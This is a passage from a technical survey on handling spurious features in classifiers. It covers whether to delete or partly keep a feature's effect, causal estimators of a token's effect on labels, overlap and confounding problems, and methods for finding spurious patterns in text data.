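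With a third core feature, deletion can help one group and hurt another. Let the true weights be [2, 2, 2], let s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, and let the training example be [1, 0, 0]. The full model then behaves like [2, 2, −2], so its weight on z₂ is correct and its weight on z₃ is off by 4. The core model, [2, 0, 0], is off by 2 on both. If z₂ and z₃ are uncorrelated with mean zero, deletion raises the error for any group in which the variance of z₂ is more than three times that of z₃, and lowers it for any group in which the ratio is smaller.

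### The general condition

Khani and Liang's Proposition 1 covers any number of features and examples. Let Π be the projection onto the *seen directions*, the combinations of core features that the training examples contain, so that I − Π gives the unseen ones. Let Σ = E[zzᵀ] describe how the core features vary in the test data or in one group of it. The full model's weight on s is

ŵ = β*ᵀΠθ* / (1 + β*ᵀΠβ*)

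This is large when s and the label depend on the seen directions in similar ways. Two more quantities describe the unseen directions:

- A = β*ᵀ(I − Π)Σ(I − Π)θ*, which is positive when s and the label also agree there
- B = β*ᵀ(I − Π)Σ(I − Π)β*, which measures how much s varies there

The full model's error minus the core model's error is ŵ²B − 2ŵA. Deleting s therefore raises the error exactly when ŵ lies between 0 and 2A/B. For this to happen, the agreement between s and the label must have the same sign in the unseen directions as in the seen ones, and the full model must not put too much weight on s. In the one-example case, ŵ = 1 and 2A/B = 4/α, which gives the same range for α as before.

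A developer can't skip this calculation just by checking that s and the label depend on different core features, because deletion can still raise the error. Corollary 1 shows that with at least four core features and fewer than d − 1 training examples, for any θ* and β* that are not multiples of each other, there is a training set with two test sets such that deletion raises the error on one and lowers it on the other. If s and the label depend on different core features, and the core features in the test data are also uncorrelated and have equal variance, deletion never raises the error (Corollary 3).

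Balancing the data on s and the label y gives no such guarantee. Corollary 2 shows that even when the values of s and y are fixed, deleting s can help or hurt depending on the rest of the data. In one of Khani and Liang's examples, θ* = [1, 0, 1, 0] and β* = [1, 1, −1, −1]. The training examples are [1, 0, 0, 0], with label 1, and [0, 1, 0, 0], with label 0, and s is 1 for both. The full model still gives s a weight of 1/3. The test examples [0, 2, 1, 0] and [0, 2, 0, 1] also have labels 1 and 0, and s is 1 for both. On these, the full model's average squared error is 0.94, compared with 0.50 for the core model. But on [0, −2, 1, −4] and [0, 1, 0, 0], which have the same values of s and y, the full model makes no error and the core model's average is still 0.50.

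### What the theory implies for partial control

The same formula gives the best weight on s. If a developer fixes that weight at w and refits the others, the error changes by w²B − 2wA compared with deleting s. This change is smallest at w = A/B. In the one-example case, the best weight is 2/α. The table gives errors as multiples of the average of z₂². Ordinary training always sets the weight on s to 1 here.

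| α | Error without s | Error with s | Best weight on s |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 | 9 | −2 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 4 | 9 | 0.40 |

At α = 3 and α = 5, the best weight on s lies between zero and the weight from ordinary training, so reducing the effect of s works better than removing it or leaving it unchanged. At α = 1 the best weight is larger than the ordinary one, and at α = −1 it is negative. These cases can't be distinguished from the training data, because A and B depend only on directions that the training examples lack.

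The true effect of s doesn't help as a target either, because it is zero when the label depends on z alone. A developer who aimed for it would delete the feature. So Khani and Liang's theory shows that deletion can reduce accuracy, but it doesn't justify any particular partial effect.

### Experiments with 500 to 1,000 labeled examples

Khani and Liang tested the idea on three datasets, repeating each experiment 50 times.

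- **Double-MNIST** joins two images of handwritten digits. The label is the left digit, and the spurious feature is the label of the right digit, which matches the left one 90% of the time. A two-layer neural network trained on 1,000 labeled pairs.
- **CelebA** contains photographs of celebrities. The label is whether the person wears lipstick, and the spurious feature is whether the person wears earrings. The same kind of network trained on 1,000 labeled photographs.
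- **Toxic comments** come from Wikipedia. The spurious features are 17 identity terms such as "gay" and "black", which the core model sees only as one common placeholder. A logistic regression trained on 500 labeled comments.

The table gives accuracy in percent. "Self-trained" refers to a third model, described below, that also does not use the feature. The last column gives the full model's accuracy when each test example receives whichever value of the feature is worst for it.

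| Data and group | Share of data | With feature | Without | Self-trained | With, worst value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-MNIST, all | 100 | 92.7 | 92.1 | 92.7 | 47.3 |
| Same digits | 90 | 96.6 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 49.6 |
| Different digits | 10 | 53.4 | 64.1 | 56.7 | 24.4 |
| CelebA, all | 100 | 83.5 | 82.5 | 83.2 | 66.7 |
| Neither | 52.0 | 85.4 | 82.0 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| Earrings only | 3.4 | 33.3 | 59.1 | 58.7 | 33.3 |
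| Lipstick only | 28.8 | 79.6 | 85.2 | 84.8 | 79.6 |
| Both | 15.8 | 95.0 | 84.1 | 85.2 | 76.4 |
| Toxic comments, all | 100 | 90.1 | 89.0 | 89.6 | 74.9 |

Deletion lowered total accuracy on all three datasets, but only by 0.6 to 1.1 points. Accuracy within groups changed much more, rising from 33.3% to 59.1% among people wearing only earrings and falling from 95.0% to 84.1% among those wearing both earrings and lipstick. Average group accuracy on CelebA rose from 73.3% to 77.6%. Whether deletion counts as a loss in this experiment therefore depends on the measure.

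Among 17 identity terms, the largest difference in accuracy between any two fell from 70.1 points to 28.4 for toxic comments and from 20.5 to 1.8 for non-toxic comments. But accuracy on toxic comments containing "gay" dropped by 40 points, while accuracy on non-toxic ones rose by 19. A moderator who mainly wants to catch abuse would judge that tradeoff differently from one who mainly wants to avoid silencing people.

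The loss in accuracy also depends on the amount of labeled data. Khani and Liang found that the gap between the two Double-MNIST models narrowed as they added labeled examples. This fits the theory, in which both linear models predict perfectly once the examples cover every direction. With 50,000 labeled pairs, the network reached 98.3% accuracy. The experiments therefore suggest that deleting the feature lowers accuracy mainly when labels are scarce.

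Deletion in these experiments also removes only the explicit statement of the feature. The photograph still shows the earrings, and the joined image still contains the right digit, so the core model can partly infer the feature from the image. On Double-MNIST, it correctly classified 94.8% of pairs with matching digits and 64.1% of the others. A model that ignored the right digit would be about equally accurate on both. Completely removing the digit's influence might reduce accuracy by more or less than 0.6 points.

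### When someone changes the feature

The last column of the table measures *robust accuracy*. The corresponding *robust error* is

E[max over s′ of loss(y, M(z, s′))]

where M is the model and s′ is any permitted value of the feature. The core model doesn't use the feature, so its robust error equals its ordinary error. Khani and Liang prove that the full model's robust error is never lower than that, provided the permitted values of s cover the range it could take. The reason is that some value of s always makes the full model give the core model's prediction. In the one-example case that value is z₁, since z₁ + s is then 2z₁. The worst value must do at least as much damage.

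In the experiments, when an adversary chose the worst value of the spurious feature for every example, the full model's accuracy fell from 90.1% to 74.9% on comments, from 83.5% to 66.7% on CelebA and from 92.7% to 47.3% on Double-MNIST. If someone can edit the feature freely, gaining about one point of accuracy by keeping it is not worth this risk. This is a severe test, though, and a developer whose users have no reason to alter the feature may care more about ordinary accuracy. The risk also matters for reward models, because optimizing against them can find inputs that exploit the feature to score well.

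### Several spurious features

Deleting one spurious feature can increase reliance on another. Khani and Liang give an example with true weights [2, 2, 2] on z₁, z₂ and z₃, the training example [1, 0, 0], and two spurious features, s₁ = z₁ − 3z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − 3z₃. A model with both spurious features gives each a weight of 2/3, so its effective weights on z are [2, −2, −2]. Without s₂, the weight on s₁ rises to 1 and the effective weights become [2, −3, 0]. The estimate for z₃ improves, but the one for z₂ gets worse. Deleting both features gives [2, 0, 0], which improves both estimates compared with the original model. Their general formula shows the same shift whenever two features push the prediction in the same way in the training data, because removing one means the other needs a larger weight to fit the data.

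An experiment on CelebA tested for this effect by comparing a model that used hair color and earrings with one that used only earrings. Without hair color, accuracy for people wearing only earrings fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. The loss from choosing the worst earring value grew from 15.4 to 16.8 points, so the effect was present but small.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, derives an exact condition for classification. The method randomizes a feature instead of deleting it, for example by pasting a bird onto a random background while keeping its label. In a simplified linear model, a classifier adds the strengths of the core feature and every spurious feature that agrees with the label, then subtracts the strengths of those that disagree. The classifier is right if the total is positive, and randomizing a feature removes its term.

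Suppose the strengths are 3 for the bird, 2.5 for the background and 4 for a watermark. A picture with the usual background and a misleading watermark scores 3 + 2.5 − 4 = 1.5, so the classifier gets it right. Once the developer randomizes the background, it no longer helps offset the watermark, so the score falls to −1 and the classifier gets the picture wrong. In general, randomizing a feature that agrees with the label makes the classifier start getting a group wrong when the group's total is positive but no larger than that feature's strength. The worst total, where both features mislead, still rises from −3.5 to −1. Alavi proves that worst-group accuracy never falls in this model as the developer randomizes more features, even though accuracy on individual groups can fall.

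Alavi then tested a pretrained image network, ResNet-50, on pictures of birds with spurious backgrounds and watermarks. Randomizing only the background lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4%, and to 98.2% when both features were random. Accuracy fell much more in a network trained from scratch to tell cats from dogs, with four added spurious features. The average drop was 32.7 points on images where the newly randomized feature had agreed with the label and another feature was still misleading. This network had reached 99.2% on ordinary test images, but could reach only about 73% from the animals alone. Removing a feature lowers accuracy more when the model has little else to rely on, and pretraining can give it other useful features.

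### Keeping the accuracy without the feature

Khani and Liang's own remedy is *robust self-training*, which uses unlabeled examples in three steps:

1. Train the full model on the labeled examples.
2. Use it to label the unlabeled examples provisionally.
3. Train a model without s on the true and provisional labels together.

In the linear setting, with more than d independent unlabeled examples, the final model makes exactly the same predictions as the full model without using s. In the one-example case, it learns the weights [2, α] directly on the core features.

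Self-training recovered all of the total accuracy lost on Double-MNIST, 0.7 of the 1.0 points lost on CelebA and 0.6 of the 1.1 lost on comments. The original losses are therefore weak evidence for keeping some of the feature's direct effect, since a developer with enough unlabeled data can set that effect to zero and recover most of the lost accuracy. Khani and Liang did not test a model with an intermediate weight on the feature, so their results don't show how such a model would compare.

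Self-training also reproduces the full model's mistakes. If α is 5, the final model learns [2, 5] and does worse than deletion alone. On Double-MNIST, accuracy on pairs with different digits was 56.7%, compared with 64.1% for deletion alone, so the minority group lost most of its gain from deletion. On CelebA, the minority groups kept nearly all of their gain, which is better than the theory predicts.

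The comments had another problem that unlabeled data could not solve. Annotators had marked some harmless remarks, such as "username is gay", as toxic, and other comments are toxic when they mention one identity but not another. In both cases the identity term helps predict the label even when the rest of the text stays the same, so the theory's assumption that the term is redundant does not hold.

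The unlabeled data in these tests came from the same source as the labeled data. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) examines a related method, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker one's labels. The method's gains shrink noticeably when the share of minority examples differs a lot between the labeled and unlabeled data. Such a difference could arise when a developer collects unlabeled examples from a new website.

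### Penalties on the weights

Khani and Liang's models fit the training data perfectly, while developers often accept a looser fit to get smaller weights. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study *ridge regression*, which adds a penalty on the sum of squared weights. In their setup, the label depends only on the core features and noise. With enough data and no penalty, the model barely relies on the spurious feature. As the penalty grows from zero, the model relies on that feature more, and test error at first falls. They prove that, with enough data and core features that are uncorrelated and equally variable, the penalty with the lowest test error leaves some reliance on the spurious feature.

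A small calculation shows why deleting a redundant feature can reduce accuracy, and that the loss may be small. Let the label equal a core feature x, and let a background feature b have a correlation of 0.5 with x, both with mean 0 and variance 1. Without a penalty, the weights are 1 on x and 0 on b. A penalty of 0.5 times the sum of squared weights changes them to 0.625 and 0.125, because b can partly make up for the lower weight on x. The squared error is then 0.109, compared with 0.111 if the developer deletes b and keeps the same penalty. If the background later becomes unrelated to x, the error rises to 0.156 with b but stays at 0.111 without it. Bombari and Mondelli likewise say that the benefit does not carry over to data in which the two features are independent.

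A general penalty on weights is therefore not a form of partial control. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, warn that such penalties also shrink the weights of features that cause the label, as happened to x. A penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights can move all the weight from a causal feature to a spurious one if the two are perfectly correlated. They also state that a squared penalty never increases the weight on a spurious feature, but in the calculation above it raised the weight on b from 0 to 0.125. Their proof sketch establishes shrinkage along certain combinations of features, which does not guarantee shrinkage for each feature.

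### Networks that learn their own features

Khani and Liang's theory takes the core features as given, but a neural network has to build useful features during training, and a spurious feature can interfere with this. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyzes a two-layer network trained on data whose label depends on whether two inputs differ. Neither input is informative alone, so the network must learn to combine them. A third, spurious input agrees with the label in most examples.

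The network learns the third input first, and exponentially fast. It soon fits the majority group so well that learning the real rule would reduce the training error only slightly. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority group and 0% on the minority group. Deleting the third input therefore helps here, because the same number of samples would then be enough to learn the rule. The theorem requires the minority share to shrink toward zero as the number of inputs grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar also have preliminary evidence that, with a fixed share, the network eventually learns the rule too, though it keeps the spurious feature.

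Pretrained models already have many useful features, so the difficulty is often in weighting them. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) tests linear classifiers on the internal features of such models. *Whitening* rescales and recombines the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, without deleting any. It significantly improved worst-group and average group accuracy on two image datasets, but made no clear difference on MultiNLI, a natural language inference dataset. The image results are consistent with Khani and Liang's explanation that the problem comes from which solution training prefers among those that fit the training data.

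Correcting a pretrained model can still make it less accurate on some questions. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on examples where a spurious cue misleads. As the share of these examples grew, accuracy rose on questions with new kinds of misleading cues but fell on ordinary questions.

A pretrained model's reliance on a feature may also have been justified before fine-tuning made it too strong. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, therefore try to block only the reliance that fine-tuning adds. They fine-tune once, find the dominant direction of the change in the weights, then fine-tune again from the start while preventing changes along that direction. They aim to keep the feature's effect at its level before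 fine-tuning, which need not be zero.

In one test, they fine-tuned a small language model on financial advice from Reddit, 70% of it right-leaning. The probability of a right-leaning answer to unrelated political questions rose from 0.336 to 0.473. Their method limited it to 0.397, while removing the same direction from the model's activations during use limited it to 0.416. The financial answers scored 0.99 out of 5 with their method and 0.82 with removal. The original model scored 1.69, so all the fine-tuned versions were worse at the task. In a second test, on bad medical advice, removing the direction during training preserved the trained style better than their method (2.85 against 2.28 out of 5) but left more harmful answers to general questions (1.3% against 0.5%).

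## Estimating how much of the effect to keep

The natural target for partial control is the token's true effect, which cannot be observed directly in training data because each text either contains the token or lacks it. Annotators could label edited copies of the texts, but that is often too expensive. Bansal and Sharma instead estimate the effect from the original labels and compare three ways of doing so.

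### Three estimators

The *direct* estimate comes from a classifier f trained in the ordinary way:

direct estimate = average of f(X, 1) − f(X, 0)

This estimate is the effect the classifier learned in ordinary training. If the classifier exaggerates the token's effect, the estimate will be too large, and a developer who used it as the target would leave the classifier roughly unchanged.

The *doubly robust* estimate corrects f by using its errors. It needs the *propensity* p(X), the probability that a text whose other words are X contains the token. Each text gets a weight r, and Y is its label in the data:

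r(X, T) = T/p(X) − (1 − T)/(1 − p(X))

doubly robust estimate = direct estimate + average of r(X, T) · (Y − f(X, T))

A text with the token has weight 1/p(X), and a text without it has weight −1/(1 − p(X)), so unusual combinations of token and wording count most. A classifier that relies too much on the token makes its mistakes on these texts.

In the 200 invented film reviews, the token appears in 80% of those with positive wording and 10% of those with negative wording. Suppose a classifier gives the token an effect of 0.30, when the true effect is 0.10. Its probabilities are correct for the common combinations, but it assigns a probability of 0.65 instead of 0.85 to reviews with positive wording and no token, and 0.45 instead of 0.25 to reviews with negative wording and the token.

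- The 20 reviews with positive wording and no token have a weight of −5 and an average error of 0.20, which adds up to −20.
- The 10 reviews with negative wording and the token have a weight of 10 and an average error of −0.20, which also adds up to −20.

Dividing −40 by 200 gives a correction of −0.20, so the estimate falls from 0.30 to 0.10. The whole correction comes from 30 reviews. The estimate is called "doubly robust" because it is right on average if either f or p is correct.

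The weights make sense only if there is *overlap*, meaning that for any X, the text could occur either with or without the token (0 < p(X) < 1). Text often comes close to violating this. Bansal and Sharma's example is the word "kill", which hardly ever appears in a comment about a happy event. If p(X) is 0.01, a text with the token has a weight of 100. Among 200 texts, changing that one text's label would move the estimate by 0.5, and misjudging its propensity as 0.005 would double its weight. The average squared weight for texts with the same X is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at p = 0.5 and 101 at p = 0.01. Random variation in the labels therefore adds about 25 times as much variance to the correction at p = 0.01 as at p = 0.5.

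The *Riesz* estimate uses the same correction but learns the weights without estimating propensities first. It takes its name from a theorem which implies that, for any well-behaved function h of the text, the correct weights r satisfy

average of h(X, 1) − h(X, 0) = average of r(X, T) · h(X, T)

Let s be the weights that a neural network is learning. They should minimize the average of (r − s)², which equals r² − 2rs + s². The term r² does not depend on s, so training can ignore it. Putting h = s into the identity replaces the average of rs with the average of s(X, 1) − s(X, 0). The network can therefore minimize

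average of s(X, T)² − 2(s(X, 1) − s(X, 0))

which no longer contains the unknown r. Bansal and Sharma use one network with two output layers, one for the weights and one for the label.

With unlimited data, this procedure produces the propensity weights, so it can't make up for combinations that never occur. It helps when data is limited, because it avoids dividing by a small, badly estimated number. For the word "kill", comments that also contained other violent language got weights of 1.69 and 1.87, while comments with little of it got 6.13 and 6.14. This is the right pattern, but the weights are only approximate. Two harmless comments without the word got −0.56 and −0.82, although the exact weight for such a comment is −1/(1 − p), which is at most −1.

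### A test with a planted effect

To check the estimators, Bansal and Sharma needed data in which they knew the true effect. They started from CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled as toxic or not, and built the test in four steps:

1. They trained a classifier to predict toxicity, with about 78% accuracy. Its prediction W plays the part of the writer's intent.
2. They set T equal to W, except in a small share of comments where they reversed it. This share, which they call the overlap, was 1%, 5% or 10%.
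3. They put the word "Treated" in front of a comment if T was 1 and "Untreated" if T was 0.
4. They drew a new label that was positive with probability (1 − τ)Y + τT, where Y is the original label.

Changing T from 0 to 1 raises this probability by τ, so τ is the true effect. The table gives the errors in percentage points for BERT, a pretrained language model, and DistilBERT, a smaller version of it. "Propensity" is the doubly robust estimate with estimated propensities.

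| Model | True effect | Overlap | Direct | Propensity | Riesz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 10 | 1% | 8.38 | 8.53 | 2.68 |
| BERT | 30 | 1% | 22.06 | 29.02 | 0.62 |
| BERT | 50 | 1% | 20.36 | 47.28 | 1.42 |
| BERT | 50 | 5% | 17.42 | 31.41 | 1.53 |
| BERT | 50 | 10% | 11.59 | 13.16 | 0.11 |
| DistilBERT | 10 | 1% | 15.23 | 5.81 | 5.91 |
| DistilBERT | 30 | 1% | 18.79 | 23.48 | 16.45 |
| DistilBERT | 50 | 1% | 16.95 | 61.88 | 15.62 |
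| DistilBERT | 50 | 5% | 11.07 | 36.11 | 1.50 |

With 7,000 training comments, a 1% overlap leaves only about 70 that help separate the token from the intent. If the true effect is 50 points, comparing the labels of comments with and without the token would be off by roughly 27 points, judging from W's 78% accuracy. The direct estimate is only a little better, and the propensity estimate is much worse. The Riesz estimate is far more accurate with BERT, but with DistilBERT at 1% overlap it is off by about 16 points when the true effect is 30 or 50 points.

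The smallest errors in the table probably make Riesz look more precise than it is. Bansal and Sharma ran each test three times and report 1.42 with a spread of 3.37. Three absolute errors that average 1.42 can't vary that much, so 1.42 is probably the error of the average estimate, in which high and low runs partly canceled out. A developer who runs the estimator once should expect an error of several points. The test is also easier than most real problems, because the confounder has only two values and the token is an artificial word at the start of the text.

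For real tokens, the three methods give different targets, and the true values are unknown. With BERT, the estimated effect of "kill" on toxicity was 18.5 points with the direct method, 15.8 with Riesz and 36.3 with propensities. For a high score in a film review, the estimates were 71.9, 52.5 and 45.1, in the same order. The film estimates compare a high score with a deleted low score, because Bansal and Sharma used only reviews with a score of 7 to 9 or of 2 to 4, marked the high scores and deleted the low ones. A developer might instead want to know the effect of adding a high score to a review that never had one, which might be smaller.

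### Representing the rest of the text

A model has to represent the rest of the text as numbers before it can estimate the weights. If a classifier can tell from those numbers whether the token was there, overlap disappears even though both versions of the text are possible. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, prove a bound on how much overlap can remain. Let E be the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve when guessing from the representation whether the token was present. Each text with a propensity between c and 1 − c adds at least c to the expected number of wrong guesses, so the share of such texts is at most E/c. If a classifier can guess with 99.5% accuracy, at most 5% of the texts have propensities between 0.1 and 0.9.

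Their remedy is to delete or mask the words that define the feature before the model learns its representation. They tested it on simulated documents with a true effect of 0.5, using a topic model, which describes each document by the share of its words in each topic. Simply comparing documents with and without the feature gave estimates that were off by 0.110 on average.

| Representation | Documents with propensity below 0.1 or above 0.9 | Average error of the weighted estimate |
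|---|---|---|
| Full text | 99.98% | 0.090 |
| Defining words deleted | 1.7% | 0.009 |
| All linear traces of the feature erased | almost none | 0.110 |

Removing all linear information about the feature restored overlap but produced the same estimate as making no adjustment. A confounder helps predict the feature, so removing everything that predicts the feature also removes the confounder. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) describes the same dilemma, in which controlling for the full text leaves no overlap, but the estimate is confounded without any controls.

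Masking worked less well with language models and real text. In a test on Amazon reviews with simulated yes-or-no outcomes and strong confounding, it reduced the average error from 0.235 to 0.100. For a token whose true effect is 0.10, an error of that size would be as large as the effect itself.

Irrelevant words can also push estimated propensities toward 0 or 1. In *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, Zhang and Cai (2025) simulated data with good overlap, in which one hidden variable determined how likely each example was to have the feature. They gave the model many noisy stand-ins for that variable, as a text may contain many words that hint at the writer's intent. The more stand-ins they added, the more of the estimated propensities fell below 0.03 or above 0.97. They therefore train a selector that keeps only a few words. To check that it keeps enough, they test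 whether the errors in predicting the feature are related to the errors in predicting the label. If they are, the selection has left something out, though it may have done so even if they aren't.

A richer representation thus captures more of the confounding but leaves less overlap. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, put both sides of this tradeoff into one bound:

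|estimate − true effect| ≤ σ · ν · C₁ · C₂

σ² is the average squared error in predicting the label, and ν² is the average squared weight. C₁ and C₂, which the developer has to guess, describe how much the omitted parts of the text could add to the prediction of the label and to the weights. If σ is 0.4 and C₁C₂ is 0.1, the estimate could be off by 0.08 when every propensity is 0.5, but by 0.40 when every propensity is 0.01. Lin and colleagues also divide the size of the estimate by σν to get a *robustness value*. A low value means a small omission could reverse the estimate's sign.

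One study compared such estimates with the result of a clinical trial, which is rarely possible. It used Reddit posts by people taking one of two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide or tirzepatide, to estimate which drug more often led to a loss of over 5% of body weight. Most of the text representations tested gave an estimate with the right sign, but every 95% confidence interval included both the trial's result and zero. Compressing two of the larger representations to 200 numbers moved their estimates into the trial's confidence interval, which suggests that a smaller representation can help.

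If some kinds of text never contain the token, the data can't determine its effect on them. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) proposes reporting a range for the average effect over all texts, instead of dropping these texts and estimating the average over the rest. Suppose they make up a fifth of the data. Their chance of a positive label if they contained the token could be anything from 0 to 1, so the range for the average effect is at least 0.20 wide. A developer could still use a single target for the texts in which the token could plausibly occur.

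### AutoACER and hidden confounders

Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, propose a method called AutoACER for cases where the developer does not know which features are spurious. It estimates the effect eᵢ of every listed feature, then trains a classifier f to minimize

error on the labels + R · sum over features i of the average of [(f(x) − f(x′ᵢ)) − eᵢ]²

where x′ᵢ is the input x with feature i changed, and R sets the strength of the penalty. The developer never has to sort the features into spurious and genuine ones, so a slightly wrong estimate leads to a slightly wrong target instead of complete removal of a useful feature.

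Kumar and colleagues prove that a rough estimate can be enough in a simple linear case. The theorem replaces the penalty above with one that adds 1/|eᵢ| for each unit of weight on feature i. Suppose there is one genuine and one spurious feature, and the squared sizes of their weights must add up to 1. If the estimated effects are 0.5 for the genuine feature and 0.4 for the spurious one, each unit of weight adds 2 to the penalty on the genuine feature and 2.5 on the spurious one. Putting all the weight on the genuine feature gives a penalty of 2, and any other choice gives a larger one. With a strong enough penalty, the best classifier therefore ignores the spurious feature, even though the estimate of 0.4 is far from its true effect of zero. The estimates only have to rank the genuine feature above the spurious one. The result is weaker with several features of each kind. The classifier that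 uses only genuine features then beats the ordinary one if the estimated effects of the genuine features exceed those of the spurious ones by a large enough factor.

This theorem is about removing features that have no effect, so it gives little support for keeping part of a feature's effect. Under the penalty that AutoACER uses in practice, an estimated effect of 0.4 would push the learned effect toward 0.4. A developer who wants to keep the right amount of an effect therefore needs an accurate estimate of its size as well as a correct ranking.

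A synthetic dataset shows how wrong the estimated effect can be. Kumar and colleagues built short texts from three yes-or-no attributes: a cause of the label, a confounder that also affects the label, and a spurious attribute that only tends to agree with the confounder. Each attribute supplied three words, and those for the spurious attribute were film genres such as "horror" or "comedy". A harder version left out the confounder's words. The true effect of the spurious attribute was zero in both versions.

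| How often the spurious attribute agrees with the confounder | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riesz, confounder in the text | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Direct, confounder hidden | −0.01 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Riesz, confounder hidden | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

More data would not fix the estimates in the lower two rows. In this dataset, the confounder raises the chance of a positive label by 0.69. If the spurious attribute matches the confounder in a share k of the texts, the attribute's association with the label is 0.69 × (2k − 1), which is 0.41 at 80% and 0.68 at 99%. The estimates are close to these values. With the confounder hidden, the estimators measure the association correctly, but the data provide no way to distinguish it from a causal effect. An estimate of 0.7 could be a good target for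 prediction while the association holds, but it would do harm if the association broke.

Estimates can also go wrong without a hidden confounder. Kumar and colleagues expected the author's race (inferred from dialect) to have no effect on sentiment in a set of tweets, but the estimated effect rose to 0.37 when race and sentiment agreed 99% of the time. They also found that the doubly robust correction made the Riesz estimate worse on their synthetic texts, so they left it out. Bansal and Sharma's good results with that correction may not carry over to every dataset.

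Hidden confounders are less of a problem when annotators decide on the label by reading only the text, since everything that influences them is then in the text. Kumar and colleagues prove that a developer can work out the effect of an attribute A in this case:

P(Y if one sets A) = sum over texts X of P(Y given X) · P(X if one sets A)

One edits the attribute and predicts which labels annotators would give the resulting texts. This requires realistic edits and a good model of those labels.

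The formula does not apply when the label produces the text, as when a reviewer's opinion comes before the review. Every word, even "wonderful", then has a true effect of zero in the strict sense, and a developer who set all the targets to zero would train the classifier to ignore the words it needs. In such data, the estimators measure how strongly a word indicates the label, given the other words, which can still be a sensible target for prediction. Kumar and colleagues therefore say that AutoACER has no guarantee for such data, and Bansal and Sharma concede that their own causal assumptions may not hold for film reviews.

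### Biased labels

An estimator can only measure the effect of a token on the labels in the data. If annotators treated the token unfairly, a perfect estimate includes their bias. Bansal and Sharma estimated the effects of several words on toxicity labels in CivilComments:

| Word | Estimated effect (points) | Share of comments with the word labeled toxic |
|---|---|---|
| gay | 22.30 | 66% |
| racist | 14.61 | 75% |
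| black | 12.87 | 69% |
| white | 9.91 | 67% |
| hate | 5.81 | 68% |
| you're | 1.99 | 58% |
| president | 0.19 | 55% |
| guys | 0.13 | 58% |

The result for "guys" shows the benefit of adjusting for the other words. The data contain equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, so the 58% suggests a link with toxicity, but the estimated effect is almost zero. "Gay" has a larger estimated effect than "racist" or "hate". Bansal and Sharma take this as a possible sign of annotator bias, since mentioning a group should not make a comment toxic. Some of the 22.3 points could also come from comments that use the word as an insult, or from confounding that the model didn't adjust for. The estimate alone can't distinguish these explanations.

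Using 22.3 points as the target would teach the classifier to keep treating the word as a sign of toxicity. Someone has to decide on other grounds that the effect should be zero, or collect fairer labels and estimate the effect again. Bansal and Sharma similarly suggest, as future work, estimating effects on labels already corrected for bias.

### Finding the features that need a target

Developers also need to know which features' effects to estimate. An early method, from Wang and Culotta's *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020), matches each sentence that contains a given word with the most similar context without it. The average difference between the labels in each pair estimates the word's effect. For example, they matched "it's refreshing to see a movie that" with "it's rare to see a movie that", and the labels differed. When they matched a phrase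 about the direction of Spielberg with one about the direction of Kevin, the labels agreed.

Matching also needs overlap, and some words have no close match. Wang and Culotta therefore trained a second classifier on the effect estimates and the quality of the matches, using 200 to 300 words that people had marked as spurious or genuine. Given one spurious and one genuine word, it ranked them correctly 66% to 82% of the time, depending on the dataset. It outputs the probability that a word is spurious, which helps a developer decide which words to delete but not how much of a word's effect to keep.

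UNMASK, the method that Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, can also find patterns larger than a single word. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads training texts without their labels and writes candidate patterns as short computer tests, such as whether the second sentence contains "never" or "no".
2. The program runs these tests on 5,000 training examples. It keeps the patterns that have a statistically significant link with a label in one part of the data and again in the rest.
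3. It checks whether the trained classifier predicts that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
4. It measures the learned effect by having a language model edit the pattern out, as described earlier, while a second model checks that the meaning is the same.

UNMASK found ten patterns in a natural language inference dataset. The edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa, a related model, on six, so a developer has to repeat the last two steps for each classifier. UNMASK also found ten patterns in CivilComments, covering six of the eight identity groups that the dataset tracks. A simpler method that ranks single words by their association with toxicity found only insults.

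On two sets of film reviews, the edits confirmed none of the 13 patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava could test. Sentiment words may still affect the classifier. Each edit had to preserve the sentiment, so replacing one positive word with another would leave the prediction about the same.

UNMASK measures the effect a classifier has learned, which can help a developer choose features to correct and check the classifier afterward. It does not estimate the true effect, which the correction should aim for. Its measurements are also likely to be too high for individual patterns. When a text contains several patterns, the language model usually removes them together, so the change in probability reflects all of them. In a check of 100 accepted edits, six had changed the correct label, and a classifier's prediction should change in those cases.

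## Text classifiers trained with a partial effect compared with a zero effect

An estimate of a token's true effect is useful only if a classifier can be trained to give the token that effect. Bansal and Sharma's *Feature Effect Augmentation* (FEAG) does this for any target effect, including zero. They could therefore train the same classifier on the same data with both an estimated effect and a zero effect, which is the most direct test of reducing a token's effect against removing it.

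### Two ways to set the effect

The first version of FEAG adds a penalty to the training objective:

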